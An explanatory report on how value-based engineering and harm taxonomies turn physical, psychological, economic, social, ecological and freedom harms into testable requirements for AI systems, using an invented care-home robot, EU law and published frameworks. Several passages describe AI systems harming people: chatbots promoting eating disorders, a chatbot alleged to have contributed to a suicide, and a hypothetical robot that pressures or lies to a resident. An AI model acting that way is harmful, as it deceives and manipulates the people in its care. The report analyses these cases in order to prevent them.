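# Harm categories as design requirements for AI systems, and the methods of value-based engineering

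## What does it mean to make a harm a design target?

Engineers make a harm a design target when they name it in advance, as something their system must not do to people or their surroundings, and then build and test the system against it. The harm may be a broken bone, but it may also be a panic attack, a debt, a quarrel that splits a community, a poisoned river or a loss of freedom. Several methods exist for this work. One of them is value-based engineering, which the information-systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues developed. The IEEE, a professional body of electrical and electronics engineers, published its core as the standard IEEE 7000 in 2021. (Value engineering, the practice of cutting a product's cost, is unrelated.)

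Take a care home that wants a robot to bring residents their medicine. The home could write into the contract that "the robot should be safe". No manufacturer would object, and nobody could ever show that the robot had failed to comply. The home could also write this:

*To protect residents from overdose and missed treatment, the robot must get fewer than one in 10,000 scheduled handovers wrong, whether by giving the wrong drug, the wrong dose or nothing at all. Before delivery, testers must run 30,000 handovers with prescriptions typical of the home and record no error.*

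The second version (invented, like the robot) specifies the harm, the people exposed to it, a limit and a test. The limit determines how large the test must be. If the robot erred in one handover in 10,000 on average, its chance of completing 30,000 handovers without an error would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. An error-free run is therefore fair evidence that the true rate is lower, provided that errors are independent and the test prescriptions resemble the ones the robot will meet in use. The home and the manufacturer can still disagree about specific points, such as whether the limit is too lax or the test prescriptions are too tidy.

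People who write safety standards have had this advice for decades. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for them from two international standards bodies, recommends avoiding "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information, because readers are likely to take it as an assurance that no risk remains. Drafters should name the objective instead, writing "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". They should also state requirements as verifiable performance, such as the maximum stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 km/h.

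### From a value to a test

Harm, in everyday terms, is a setback to a person, a group or an ecosystem, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. For example, a robot that has misread a prescription is in a hazardous state even before anyone takes the medication, while a nurse may still catch the error. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

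ISO/IEC break the likelihood down further, into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose the robot makes 200 handovers a day, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and works alongside a nurse who catches nine errors out of ten. An error then happens about every 50 days and reaches a resident about every 500. The home can act on any of these factors by giving the robot fewer residents to serve, buying a better prescription reader or keeping the nurse. Severity is separate and depends on the drug. A double dose of vitamin C does little, while a double dose of morphine can kill, so a requirement that counts all errors alike is still crude.

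Even the most traditional safety requirement includes a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The first edition of their guide, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), already distinguished evaluating a risk, which is empirical science, from judging whether it is acceptable, which depends on the society concerned, including its economic circumstances. Engineers can therefore measure how often a robot errs, but they cannot establish by measurement that one error in 10,000 is few enough.

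A value is something worth having or protecting, such as health, privacy or freedom. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel points out in *Design for values* (2024) that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or age, but that does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers should ask the people affected what they care about, and then consider what reasons there are to care about it.

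Values are too general to build from, so Van de Poel places two layers under them. A norm states what it takes to respect a value in a particular setting, and a design requirement makes the norm specific enough to guide the design. From here on, "requirement" means a statement of what a system or its operator must do, written so that someone can check it. Systems engineers ask for much the same thing. SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, describes "measurable" requirements that specify the characteristics and performance a system must have.

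The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) includes one of Van de Poel's own examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm that serves it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. Anyone can check these requirements with a tape measure and a count of the hens. They can also ask what the 450 cm² is for, and so work back to a value that the designers never wrote down.

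Each step from value to norm to requirement involves a choice. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, starts with users' autonomy, translates it into the norm that a system should not steer their decisions, and then into requirements such as always showing the available options. The project describes this as translation, not deduction, and another team could translate differently. The requirements depend heavily on how designers interpret the value at the start. Van de Poel describes a health app that collects as little data as possible if its designers take privacy to mean secrecy. If they take it to mean control over one's data, the app needs an interface that lets users decide what to share and with whom, and change their minds later.

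The hens also show that a design can meet a requirement without serving the value behind it. An area of 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. A farmer can comply exactly, and a visitor may still doubt that the birds are faring well. Someone at the lecture asked Van de Poel whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. He agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. Another participant remarked that things that are easy to measure are not necessarily the valuable ones. Both remarks apply to every requirement of this kind, including the one for the robot, and are a good reason to record the value and the norm alongside the number.

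### From product safety to principles for AI

For most of its history, product safety engineering considered only a few kinds of harm. In 1990 ISO/IEC defined harm as physical injury and damage to health or property, and listed mechanical, electrical, thermal, chemical, biological, fire and radiation hazards. ISO/IEC added damage to the environment in 1999, and the online technical vocabulary Electropedia still uses that wording in its entry *harm* (2013). In 2014 ISO/IEC dropped the word "physical" before "injury", so psychological injury now fits the definition more easily. The definition still doesn't cover a person who is wrongly refused a loan by a scoring program or followed around town by cameras, because neither has lost health or property.

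One idea inherited from product safety is a firm ranking of protective measures. ISO/IEC put designs that remove the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last. Guards can fail and people may not follow instructions, but protection built into the product is likely to keep working. In the care home, the first choice would be for the pharmacy to pack each dose in a sealed, coded bag, so that the robot has no prescription to misread. The second would be a locked drawer that opens only for the right code, and the last would be a sticker telling residents to check their pills.

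Computers raised concerns that the old definition of harm did not cover. Batya Friedman and colleagues in human-computer interaction developed an approach called value sensitive design. Van de Poel dates its beginnings to the 1980s, and it spread from the 1990s on. It brings human values such as privacy into the design of a system from the start, and it considers people who never use the system but are affected by it. The approach assumes that technology is not neutral, and that a device's effects on people depend on its design as well as its use.

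In the 2010s, as worry about artificial intelligence grew, companies, governments and international bodies began to publish lists of principles. Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, cites an analysis of 84 such lists by Anna Jobin and colleagues. The five most widely accepted values were transparency, fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), accountability and privacy. Spiekermann also quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who complained that the difficult part, translating such values into good practice, gets "kicked down the road like the proverbial can". An engineer who reads that a system should be fair still has to work out what that requires in practice, as the robot's manufacturer does with the demand that it be safe.

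IEEE 7000 was one answer to this complaint. Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote it, recounts its history in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022). Work began in 2016; 154 experts took part at some point, and the group replied to over a thousand comments before the seventh draft was approved in June 2021. Members decided early on that the standard should not focus primarily on better AI or ethical algorithms, because they thought that would narrow its mission. They wrote a process that organisations of any size can use to identify the values at stake in a system and turn them into requirements, from the first idea through to the design.

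The two bodies behind the safety guide adopted the text the next year as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Its use is voluntary. It also leaves part of Mittelstadt's complaint unanswered. ISO/IEC/IEEE state in its scope that it gives no specific guidance on how to design algorithms that apply values such as fairness and privacy. Engineers get a method, but they have to work out for themselves what "fair" should require of their system.

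### Avoiding harm and doing good

Value-based engineering and the safety tradition set different aims for a design. Safety engineers aim to keep harm within a tolerable limit, and there are practical reasons to stop there. A harm is often easier to specify than a good. Testers can count overdoses, and one bad handover in the test is enough to reject the robot. People who disagree about most other things will also agree that nobody should poison the residents.

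Goods are harder to specify than harms, as Spiekermann illustrates with two AI assistants. In 2017 a user who told Amazon's Alexa "I am so sad" got the reply "I wish I had arms to cuddle you". A Russian assistant from Yandex answered the same words with "No one said life is a fun event". The first reply expresses compassion and the second a certain toughness, and reasonable people will differ over which a child should grow up with. A rule against replies that encourage self-harm would be much easier to agree on, but both replies would satisfy it, so it would not settle which is better.

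Although a harm is easier to specify, its absence is still hard to confirm. Spiekermann concedes that ethical success cannot be measured precisely, whether it means preventing harm or promoting good, because nobody can observe a security breach that did not happen or say exactly how far a platform promotes knowledge. ISO/IEC likewise warn that a record with few accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. Testing before release partly addresses this difficulty because testers can deliberately provoke failures, but only those they think of.

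Requirements against harm can also be met by a system that does nothing. If the care home had limited only wrong drugs and wrong doses, a robot that never gave out medication would have complied. Including the failure to give any medication closes that gap, but the requirement then begins to describe what the robot is for.

In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) grant that technology would become more humane if engineers rigorously implemented the five common principles, which they liken to rules of hygiene. But they argue that this would not make a system ethical, because a system can respect every principle that guards against harm and still have no good purpose. In their method, engineers ask at the outset what a system could contribute to people's lives as well as what it could damage.

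Spiekermann and Winkler take an exercise with students in Vienna as a sign that lists of values "prime" people to overlook what matters in the setting. The students analysed a system for tracking the location of elderly customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. A control group, which had no list but visited the shop and talked to the customers, concluded that the most important value the system could offer was helpfulness, for instance through a large green button that summons an assistant. They also found that privacy mattered less to the customers once they got such help in return for their data. The exercise does not quite establish that the list caused the difference, because the students without it were also the ones who met the customers, and the visit alone may explain what they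 found.

After stakeholders in Spiekermann and Winkler's example have ranked helpfulness above privacy, the organisation has to compare the ranking with law and international agreements. Privacy may then move back above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply. The familiar harms thus return as limits on a design whose purpose came from somewhere else. On this reading, the two camps disagree less than the counterclaim suggests, since a requirement against falls was never meant to make a building good and value-based engineers would not defend a helpful tracking system that breaks privacy law.

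Before a design team can use any of this, someone has to settle which kinds of harm belong on the list and what counts as a system harming a person. The next questions are how to turn a value at risk into a requirement, whether value-based engineering does this better than other methods, and how to measure the result. The hardest questions are how much human safety should weigh against other values and how closely a system's decisions should follow human moral judgements.

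## Which kinds of harm belong on the list?

The rest of this report uses a working list of six kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, social and ecological harm, and harm to freedom. No published list matches it exactly. The closest is in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic examines what its systems might do along five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on individual autonomy. The list here adds only ecological harm. It could be longer, and one taxonomy has 66 types, but a design team has to get through its list in a meeting, and every serious harm needs a place on it.

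The categories sort harms by who or what is worse off and in what respect, not by cause or size. A broken wrist and an epidemic are both physical harms, and distinguishing them requires a scale of severity.

A single system can cause several kinds of harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes a fraud-detection model at the Dutch tax authority that journalists exposed in 2018. The model wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. The authority stopped their payments, and many fell into debt, which is economic harm. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so it accused immigrant families disproportionately, which is social harm. Repaying the families in full would not have removed the nationality factor, so a team that wants to avoid both harms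 needs a requirement for each.

### Bodies, minds and livelihoods

Physical harm is injury, illness or death. In the care home it includes an overdose, a fall over the robot, and the slow decline of a resident whose blood-pressure tablets never arrive. People agree on physical harm more readily than on any other kind. CSET's annotators spent a year classifying about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI systems that went wrong. Hoffmann and Frase report that the annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm.

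Hoffmann and Frase decide whether an accident involving an AI system is an AI harm by asking whether the harm would have occurred if the AI had behaved differently. They count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 as an AI harm. The car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised this one too late. They count a 2017 crash in Delhi as an ordinary accident. A driverless metro train hit a wall there because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check.

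The boundary of physical harm is hard to draw because luck can determine whether a fault injures anyone. Suppose a self-driving car cannot detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits someone, Hoffmann and Frase call this a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is a harm issue, meaning that harm could plausibly occur later. The car has the same fault in all three cases, so a requirement that counts only injuries would miss most of the evidence.

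Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health or ability to think. It ranges from passing distress through burnout to the onset or worsening of a mental illness. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave three chatbots prompts about extreme thinness, and 23% of the replies promoted eating disorders. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.ai, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company denied the allegations. A less obvious example involves Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients for Britain's health service. Researchers warned that if Dora took all the easy consultations, clinicians would see only the hard ones and might burn out sooner. This could happen even if Dora's patients were content.

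Such cases show that the harm is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites a 2025 experiment by Jiahao Qiu and colleagues in which the mental state of over 34% of users, played by language models, deteriorated after conversations with character-based chatbots. This result is a reason to look for the harm in people, but it doesn't measure how often people experience it.

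Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as any emotional or mental suffering or distress, including temporary frustration, sadness and anger. They argue that if harm began only with a psychiatric diagnosis, the concept would no longer reflect what users experience. They add that this low threshold does not make every irritating system unsafe, because a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. The difficulty is then deciding how much risk is acceptable. If one handover in 50 annoys a resident, a robot that makes 200 a day does psychological harm four times a day by this definition, and the home still has to decide how much annoyance is tolerable.

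People also disagree about whether an incident distressed anyone. In October 2020 an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the game. Hoffmann and Frase note that some would call this a disappointment, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

Economic harm is the loss of money, property, income or opportunity. Fraud is the clearest subtype, as when criminals used a deepfake in 2019 to take several hundred thousand dollars from a British firm. Economic harm also includes job loss and property damage, although product safety engineers traditionally group property damage with injury. Lost time can also count. Hoffmann and Frase suggest that a vehicle depot using AI to schedule its repairs might record delay as a harm, because a late repair can leave it without a vehicle it needs even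 if nobody loses money.

The hardest economic cases are those in which someone fails to gain something. The version of the framework that CSET built for the AI Incident Database defines financial loss as being unable to keep, have or get something monetary. Because it includes "get", the definition covers, as it should, a creditworthy applicant whom a scoring program wrongly refuses a loan. Read literally, it also covers an applicant who could never have repaid the loan and was rightly refused. Separating the two cases requires a baseline, which is a view of what the applicant would or should have received otherwise. The next section discusses baselines.

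### Societies, ecosystems and freedom

Social harm is damage to the relationships, groups and institutions that people share. An influential classification by Renee Shelby and colleagues (summarised by Fearnley and colleagues) includes representational harm (a system reinforces the low standing of a group), allocative harm (it withholds resources or opportunities from the group) and quality-of-service harm (it works worse for the group). It also includes harm to relationships between people and harm to society at large. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) gives election deepfakes as an example of harm to society, such as a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice that told people in New Hampshire not to vote.

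It is often unclear when many individual harms add up to a social one. Suppose the robot misunderstands residents with a foreign accent twice as often as other residents. Each error causes one person to miss a dose and would appear in the logs as a physical harm. The social harm becomes visible only when someone compares error rates between the two groups, because an incident report covers a single resident.

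Ecological harm is damage to animals, plants, ecosystems or the climate. It includes pollution, electronic waste, and the energy and water that data centres consume. A requirement meant to prevent another kind of harm can cause ecological harm. In the care home, the best protection against misread prescriptions was to pack every dose in its own sealed bag, which at 200 handovers a day means 73,000 discarded bags a year.

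Abercrombie and colleagues describe data centres as straining local communities by depleting their energy and water. On that description the victims are people, and the harm could as well be classed as social or economic. Someone who thinks that a river and its fish matter in themselves would count draining the river as a harm even if nobody lived nearby. The two views lead to different requirements. A company could meet the requirement to protect people by piping in water for the town, but that would not help the fish.

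Harm to freedom is the loss of a person's ability to make decisions or act on them. Imprisonment is an obvious example. In 2023 the New York Times reported that police had arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match. Surveillance can also limit freedom if people avoid going places or meeting others because someone may be watching. Manipulation is subtler because the person still makes the decision, but someone else has interfered with how they make it.

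Persuasion gradually becomes a loss of freedom. If a resident declines her sleeping pill, the robot could tell her why the doctor prescribed it, which leaves her freer than before if the reasons are sound. It could also remind her every ten minutes until she gives in, or falsely claim that the nurse will be cross. The pill is the same in each case and may even do her good, so a list limited to health would miss the harm done by the pressure or the lie. Fearnley and colleagues describe a service that keeps people watching a long video series by exploiting the sunk cost fallacy, the feeling that time already spent is a reason to continue. The viewers can stop at any time but continue without really wanting to.

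Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans the worst uses of AI, has applied since February 2025. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fearnley and colleagues and Fearnley and Habli both describe the prohibition as covering "physical or psychological" harm, but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The adopted text is wider, since significant harm can also be financial. It still seems to require some harm beyond the manipulation itself, so it would probably not cover the robot that lies to the resident for her own good. This is a reason for designers to treat freedom as a separate category.

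### Where the published lists put them

Three other lists are in use or have appeared recently. Microsoft offers developers a harms-modelling template with ten types of harm in four groups. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the cases in the AI Incident Database under 13 headings. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 types of harm in 11 categories and also classifies who or what suffers.

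| List | Physical | Psychological | Economic | Social | Ecological | Freedom | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, five dimensions | Own dimension | Own dimension | Own dimension, with property | Own dimension | Absent | Own dimension | Seven factors to consider, no published scale |
| Microsoft, ten types | Under risk of injury | Under risk of injury | Under denial of services | Under erosion of social and democratic structures | Under human rights | Liberty and privacy under human rights, manipulation under social structures | Severity, scale, probability and frequency, then an overall rating |
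| Hoffmann and Frase, two main classes | Tangible | Intangible, optional | Tangible | Intangible | Tangible | Intangible, as rights and privacy | Left to future work |
| MIT, 13 categories | Yes | Yes, added to CSET's list | Yes | Yes | Yes | As rights and privacy | Five levels, Negligible to Catastrophic |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, nine categories | Own category | Own category | Own category | Several categories | Own category | Autonomy and civil liberties, separately | Sorts harms by type |
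| Khan and Prithula, 11 categories | Own category | Own category | Two categories | Several categories | Own category | Spread over several categories | Duration and reversibility as modifiers |

The lists have different purposes, which explains some of their differences. Hoffmann and Frase wanted data that different organisations could combine, so they separated tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which an outsider usually cannot. They suggest five categories of each and let users add more. Their division reflects how easily people agree that a harm occurred, not how bad the harm is. Abercrombie and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that journalists, campaigners and the public could use. A working group of more than 25 volunteers drafted it from over 1,500 incidents in a repository called AIAAIC. They annotated cases individually, compared the results,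 and revised the definitions wherever people had classified the same case differently.

Every list includes physical and economic harm in some form, but the lists treat ecological harm differently. Hoffmann and Frase group it with damage to property, as a harm anyone can observe. Microsoft places environmental impact under infringement of human rights, next to loss of dignity and liberty. That category suits damage that hurts people, such as a poisoned well, better than damage to a marsh that nobody uses. Anthropic's list has no ecological dimension, though its staff could consider some environmental damage under shared systems. Khan and Prithula divide ecological harm most finely, with separate entries for animals, plants and ecosystems.

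Khan and Prithula offer some evidence of why the lists differ. They rated how directly each of 11 ethical theories condemns each category of harm. In their ratings, ten theories directly condemn physical harm to people. Only six directly condemn ecological harm, and the other five, including rights-based ethics, condemn it conditionally. If the ratings are right, it is odd to put environmental harm under human rights.

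The two researchers assigned the ratings themselves, though, and their statistics add less than they seem to. They report "strong consensus" on nine of the 11 categories, partly because the average scores differ significantly from zero. Their numbers fit a scale on which zero means that a theory is neutral and one means that it condemns the harm conditionally. They recorded no theory as neutral on any category, so every average had to be above zero. Readers who accept the ratings can still use the averages to rank the categories.

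The lists divide harms to freedom among even more categories. Anthropic gives autonomy its own dimension. Microsoft separates loss of liberty from manipulation, which it groups with threats to democracy. Khan and Prithula list loss of control and choice under political and legal harm, manipulation under psychological harm, and surveillance under digital harm. A team using any of these lists could still overlook the robot that badgers residents. For example, someone who reads "manipulation" under a heading about democracy will think of elections.

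Longer lists do not necessarily solve this. Khan and Prithula designed their categories to be mutually exclusive and tested each by asking whether removing it would make some morally important harm impossible to express. They also checked the taxonomy against the harms in 16 works of science fiction. But the removal test can show only that every category is needed, not that none overlap. Some plainly do, since "surveillance and privacy" and "loss of social privacy" are types in different categories.

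Their most useful addition is the table of those who can suffer harm. It includes living people, groups, institutions, animals, plants and ecosystems, as well as the dead, whose identity or reputation others can misuse. Without the table, a care home that records residents' voices to train its robot might not ask what happens to the recordings after a resident dies.

### How the lists score severity

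Teams use harm categories to decide what to look for and severity to decide what to look for first. Assessors using Microsoft's template rate severity, scale, probability and frequency, and from these reach an overall rating of low, moderate or high. In one completed example, emotional distress, loss of privacy and manipulation are rated high, while physical damage and environmental impact are rated low. Microsoft describes the result as qualitative and uses it to set priorities. Anthropic considers likelihood, scale, the populations affected, duration, causality, the technology's contribution, and how feasible mitigation is. Anthropic's list is for deciding what to do, since the feasibility of mitigation has no bearing on how bad a harm is.

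MIT's scoring is the most systematic. It uses a language model to rate each incident from the reports about it, on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic in each of 13 categories. Ten of the categories come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. According to MIT, the model's scores agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' scores agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published.

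The scores are limited in two ways. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it doesn't distinguish trivial harm from no harm or from harm that reporters missed. The incidents are also an uneven sample. When Hoffmann and Frase examined the database in 2023, over 99% of its reports were in English, and they thought it favoured newsworthy cases. A rise in severe psychological harm on the tracker could therefore mean that chatbots are doing more harm or that newspapers are covering them more.

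MIT also excludes diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. Every scale that rates single incidents has this gap, and it affects social and ecological harm most. Many incidents rated negligible may together cause serious harm that the database doesn't show.

Khan and Prithula propose two modifiers that would improve most scales: how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A resident who misses one painkiller may have a bad night and be well by morning, while one who misses an anticoagulant may have a stroke. Both are physical harms from a missed dose, but the home would want very different limits on them.

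None of these scales can be used to compare harms across categories. Even when 13 kinds of harm share the same five labels, a severe loss of privacy is not necessarily as bad as a severe injury. A later section covers how to weigh one against the other.

### What European law counts as harm

Recital 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists four of the six categories. It describes harm from AI as material or immaterial, "including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". But recitals only explain a law's purpose, and companies' duties depend on narrower definitions in its articles.

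One of these is the serious incident, which providers of high-risk AI systems must report to the authorities. Under Article 3(49) an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
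- serious harm to property or the environment

This list includes ecological harm, which recital 5 omits. It covers economic harm only as harm to property, so a family driven into debt by a scoring error would have to rely on the clause about fundamental rights. That clause is also the only one without the word "serious", so as worded it covers any breach, even though the list excludes minor injuries.

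The duties for high-risk systems were mostly due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The same law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Hoffmann and Frase had classed non-consensual deepfake pornography as an intangible harm to reputation and mental health, so lawmakers' strictest rules also cover harms that are not easy to observe.

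The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product and has a different list of harms, for which people can claim compensation from manufacturers without proving negligence. The list covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. According to the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it, though claimants may still have rights under other laws. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

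Suppose a manufacturer first puts the robot on the market in January 2027, and a defect leads it to tell a resident that her husband has died. If she develops a depressive illness that a doctor recognises, she can claim. If she is distraught for a weekend and recovers once she learns the truth, she probably cannot, although Fearnley and colleagues would count her distress as psychological harm. Both thresholds are defensible, because a court needs something that the parties can prove years later, while a designer can respond to harm earlier, when it is still easy to prevent.

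### How far should safety reach?

A team can accept all six categories and still disagree about which of them are safety issues. The safety label influences which risks receive funding, which experts governments consult, and what engineers must show before a system goes into use.

Fearnley and colleagues want system safety to cover a wider range of harms and then keep that range fixed. They argue that psychological harm should now be as central as physical harm, and they cite the precedent of social media. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as physical or psychological, and Australia legislated in 2024 to keep children under 16 off social media. Researchers also now have better tools for assessing distress, so safety engineers would not have to start from nothing.

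A bow-tie diagram is a standard tool that places an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The harm it covers does not have to be physical. In one example, the event is a chatbot producing toxic content. One cause is that developers monitor the system too little, and more adversarial testing is a barrier between the causes and the event. The consequences are minor and major psychological harm, and a limit on how much people can use the system is a barrier between the event and those consequences.

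They would leave out systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy. These emerge slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the system. Testers cannot detect them from a model's outputs, so they think the usual steps of identifying, analysing and evaluating a risk do not work. They also worry that safety would come to mean everything. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that the concept now included "pretty much all values under the sun", and the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine America's workplace safety agency also policing discrimination and retraining workers who had lost their jobs.

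The argument from method is strong for some systemic harms, because nobody can test a chatbot before release for its effect on democracy in ten years. But engineers can test for others. The Dutch tax authority could have tabulated in an afternoon how often its model wrongly accused families with one nationality and families with two. Some psychological harms, such as loneliness that grows over years of talking to a companion chatbot, are about as hard to predict as systemic ones. A team that used testability as its criterion would therefore include some systemic harms and exclude some psychological ones.

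Two of the same researchers, Fearnley and Habli, later reconsidered the recommendation. They use a theory from psychology to describe how the meaning of "safety" has changed. Nick Haslam proposed in 2016 that concepts of harm tend to "creep" horizontally to new kinds of thing and vertically to milder cases. Bullying once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It now includes shunning a colleague at work (horizontal) and single or unintended acts (vertical). Fearnley and Habli argue that safety in AI has crept horizontally to systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction, and vertically from trauma to everyday emotional wellbeing.

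They find both good and bad effects, and do not call this change progress or decline. With a wider concept of safety, people manage risks more completely. Developers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, must also state which harms they mean. But the field has split into quarrelling camps. If safety covers every good property, companies can also pass off ordinary improvements in capability as safety work, which is known as safetywashing.

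The account depends on the baseline. Fearnley and Habli start from a concept of safety that covers health (including severe psychological injury), property and the environment. But ISO/IEC widened their definition of harm twice to get that far, so this baseline is itself the result of earlier creep, which few engineers now regret. If severe psychological injury was already a safety matter, the new part of the proposal in *Risk of What?* is its low threshold, which is also the part most open to the charge of dilution.

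Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject limiting AI safety to certain kinds of harm. On what they call the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They give two arguments that this is the most useful concept of AI safety to have.

A broad definition of the field explains what existing work has in common. Some researchers confine the field to future catastrophes, but much of their own technical work is on present systems, and present harms and future catastrophes often have the same causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training data contained both. Other researchers confine the field to safety engineering, which would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

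The other argument, a practical one, is that a community will prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent than if it rules some out in advance. Some readers may fear that this would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on those risks would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it had more merit.

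The practical argument is almost true by definition if people can compare how much harm different projects would prevent. They would have to judge whether a project on biased loan decisions will prevent more harm than one on engineered viruses, and the published severity scales provide no common measure for that. Where such comparisons are unreliable, a narrower field with agreed methods may do more good than a wide one that argues about priorities. The concept still excludes some harms, so it is not trivial. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work on justice for people already harmed, on transparency for its own sake, and on whether those who control AI hold their power legitimately.

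That last exclusion affects the category of freedom. If the care home's managers could watch any resident through the robot's camera at any time but never did, no resident would be worse off in any way that the other five categories cover. Some would still feel subject to the managers' will and call that a loss of freedom. Others would say the arrangement is illegitimate but has harmed nobody so far.

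The two positions also answer different questions. Fearnley and colleagues ask what a safety engineer can assess for a particular system, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what a field of research should work on. One can therefore accept both a broad research field and a narrower safety assessment. The danger for a design team is that nobody takes responsibility for the harms outside that assessment. If the care home's safety engineer tests for overdoses and distress, the contract should name someone else to compare error rates across accents and count the plastic bags.

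## When has a system harmed someone?

Suppose a resident of the care home dies on a night when the robot failed to bring her heart medicine. She may have died because she missed the dose, or she may have been so ill that the medicine could not have saved her. Her death is a physical harm either way, but the robot may not have harmed her. A requirement not to harm anyone therefore needs a test for whether the system harmed the person.

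### Setbacks to interests

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from the orthodox view in legal theory that to harm someone is to invade one of her interests. She has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Her welfare interests are in things she needs whatever her goals are, such as health and enough money. Her ulterior interests are in the goals themselves, such as writing a book or raising a family.

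In his later book *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg set out the welfare interests, which include physical health, emotional stability, a minimal income, the capacity for friendship, a tolerable social and physical environment, and some freedom from interference and coercion. All six categories of harm have a counterpart in this list, although the ecological one appears only as a tolerable physical environment. The list suits designers because they can protect what a resident needs to pursue almost any goal, even though they cannot know what each resident hopes to do with her life.

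Interests differ from wants. A resident has an interest in her health even if she has stopped caring about it, while a football fan who has bet nothing may badly want his team to win and still have no stake in the match. Feinberg notes that people are often disappointed or frustrated without being harmed. His threshold is therefore much higher than that of Fearnley and colleagues, who count temporary frustration as psychological harm. Feinberg would not call it harm if the robot's slow speech irritated a resident for a minute, but he would if the robot made her so anxious that she stopped sleeping.

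People can also have a stake in each other's wellbeing. Feinberg thinks that maiming a child also harms the loving parent, but not a stranger who merely pities the child, because the stranger loses nothing of his own. So an overdose may also harm a resident's daughter, who will not appear in the robot's logs.

This account identifies what can be set back, as do rival accounts such as McLeod's, which ties harm to needs. But whether something has been set back depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a resident's pain rises from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale during a week on a drug, and would have risen to 9 without it. She is worse off than she was a week earlier but better off than she would have been without the drug.

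### Worse off than otherwise

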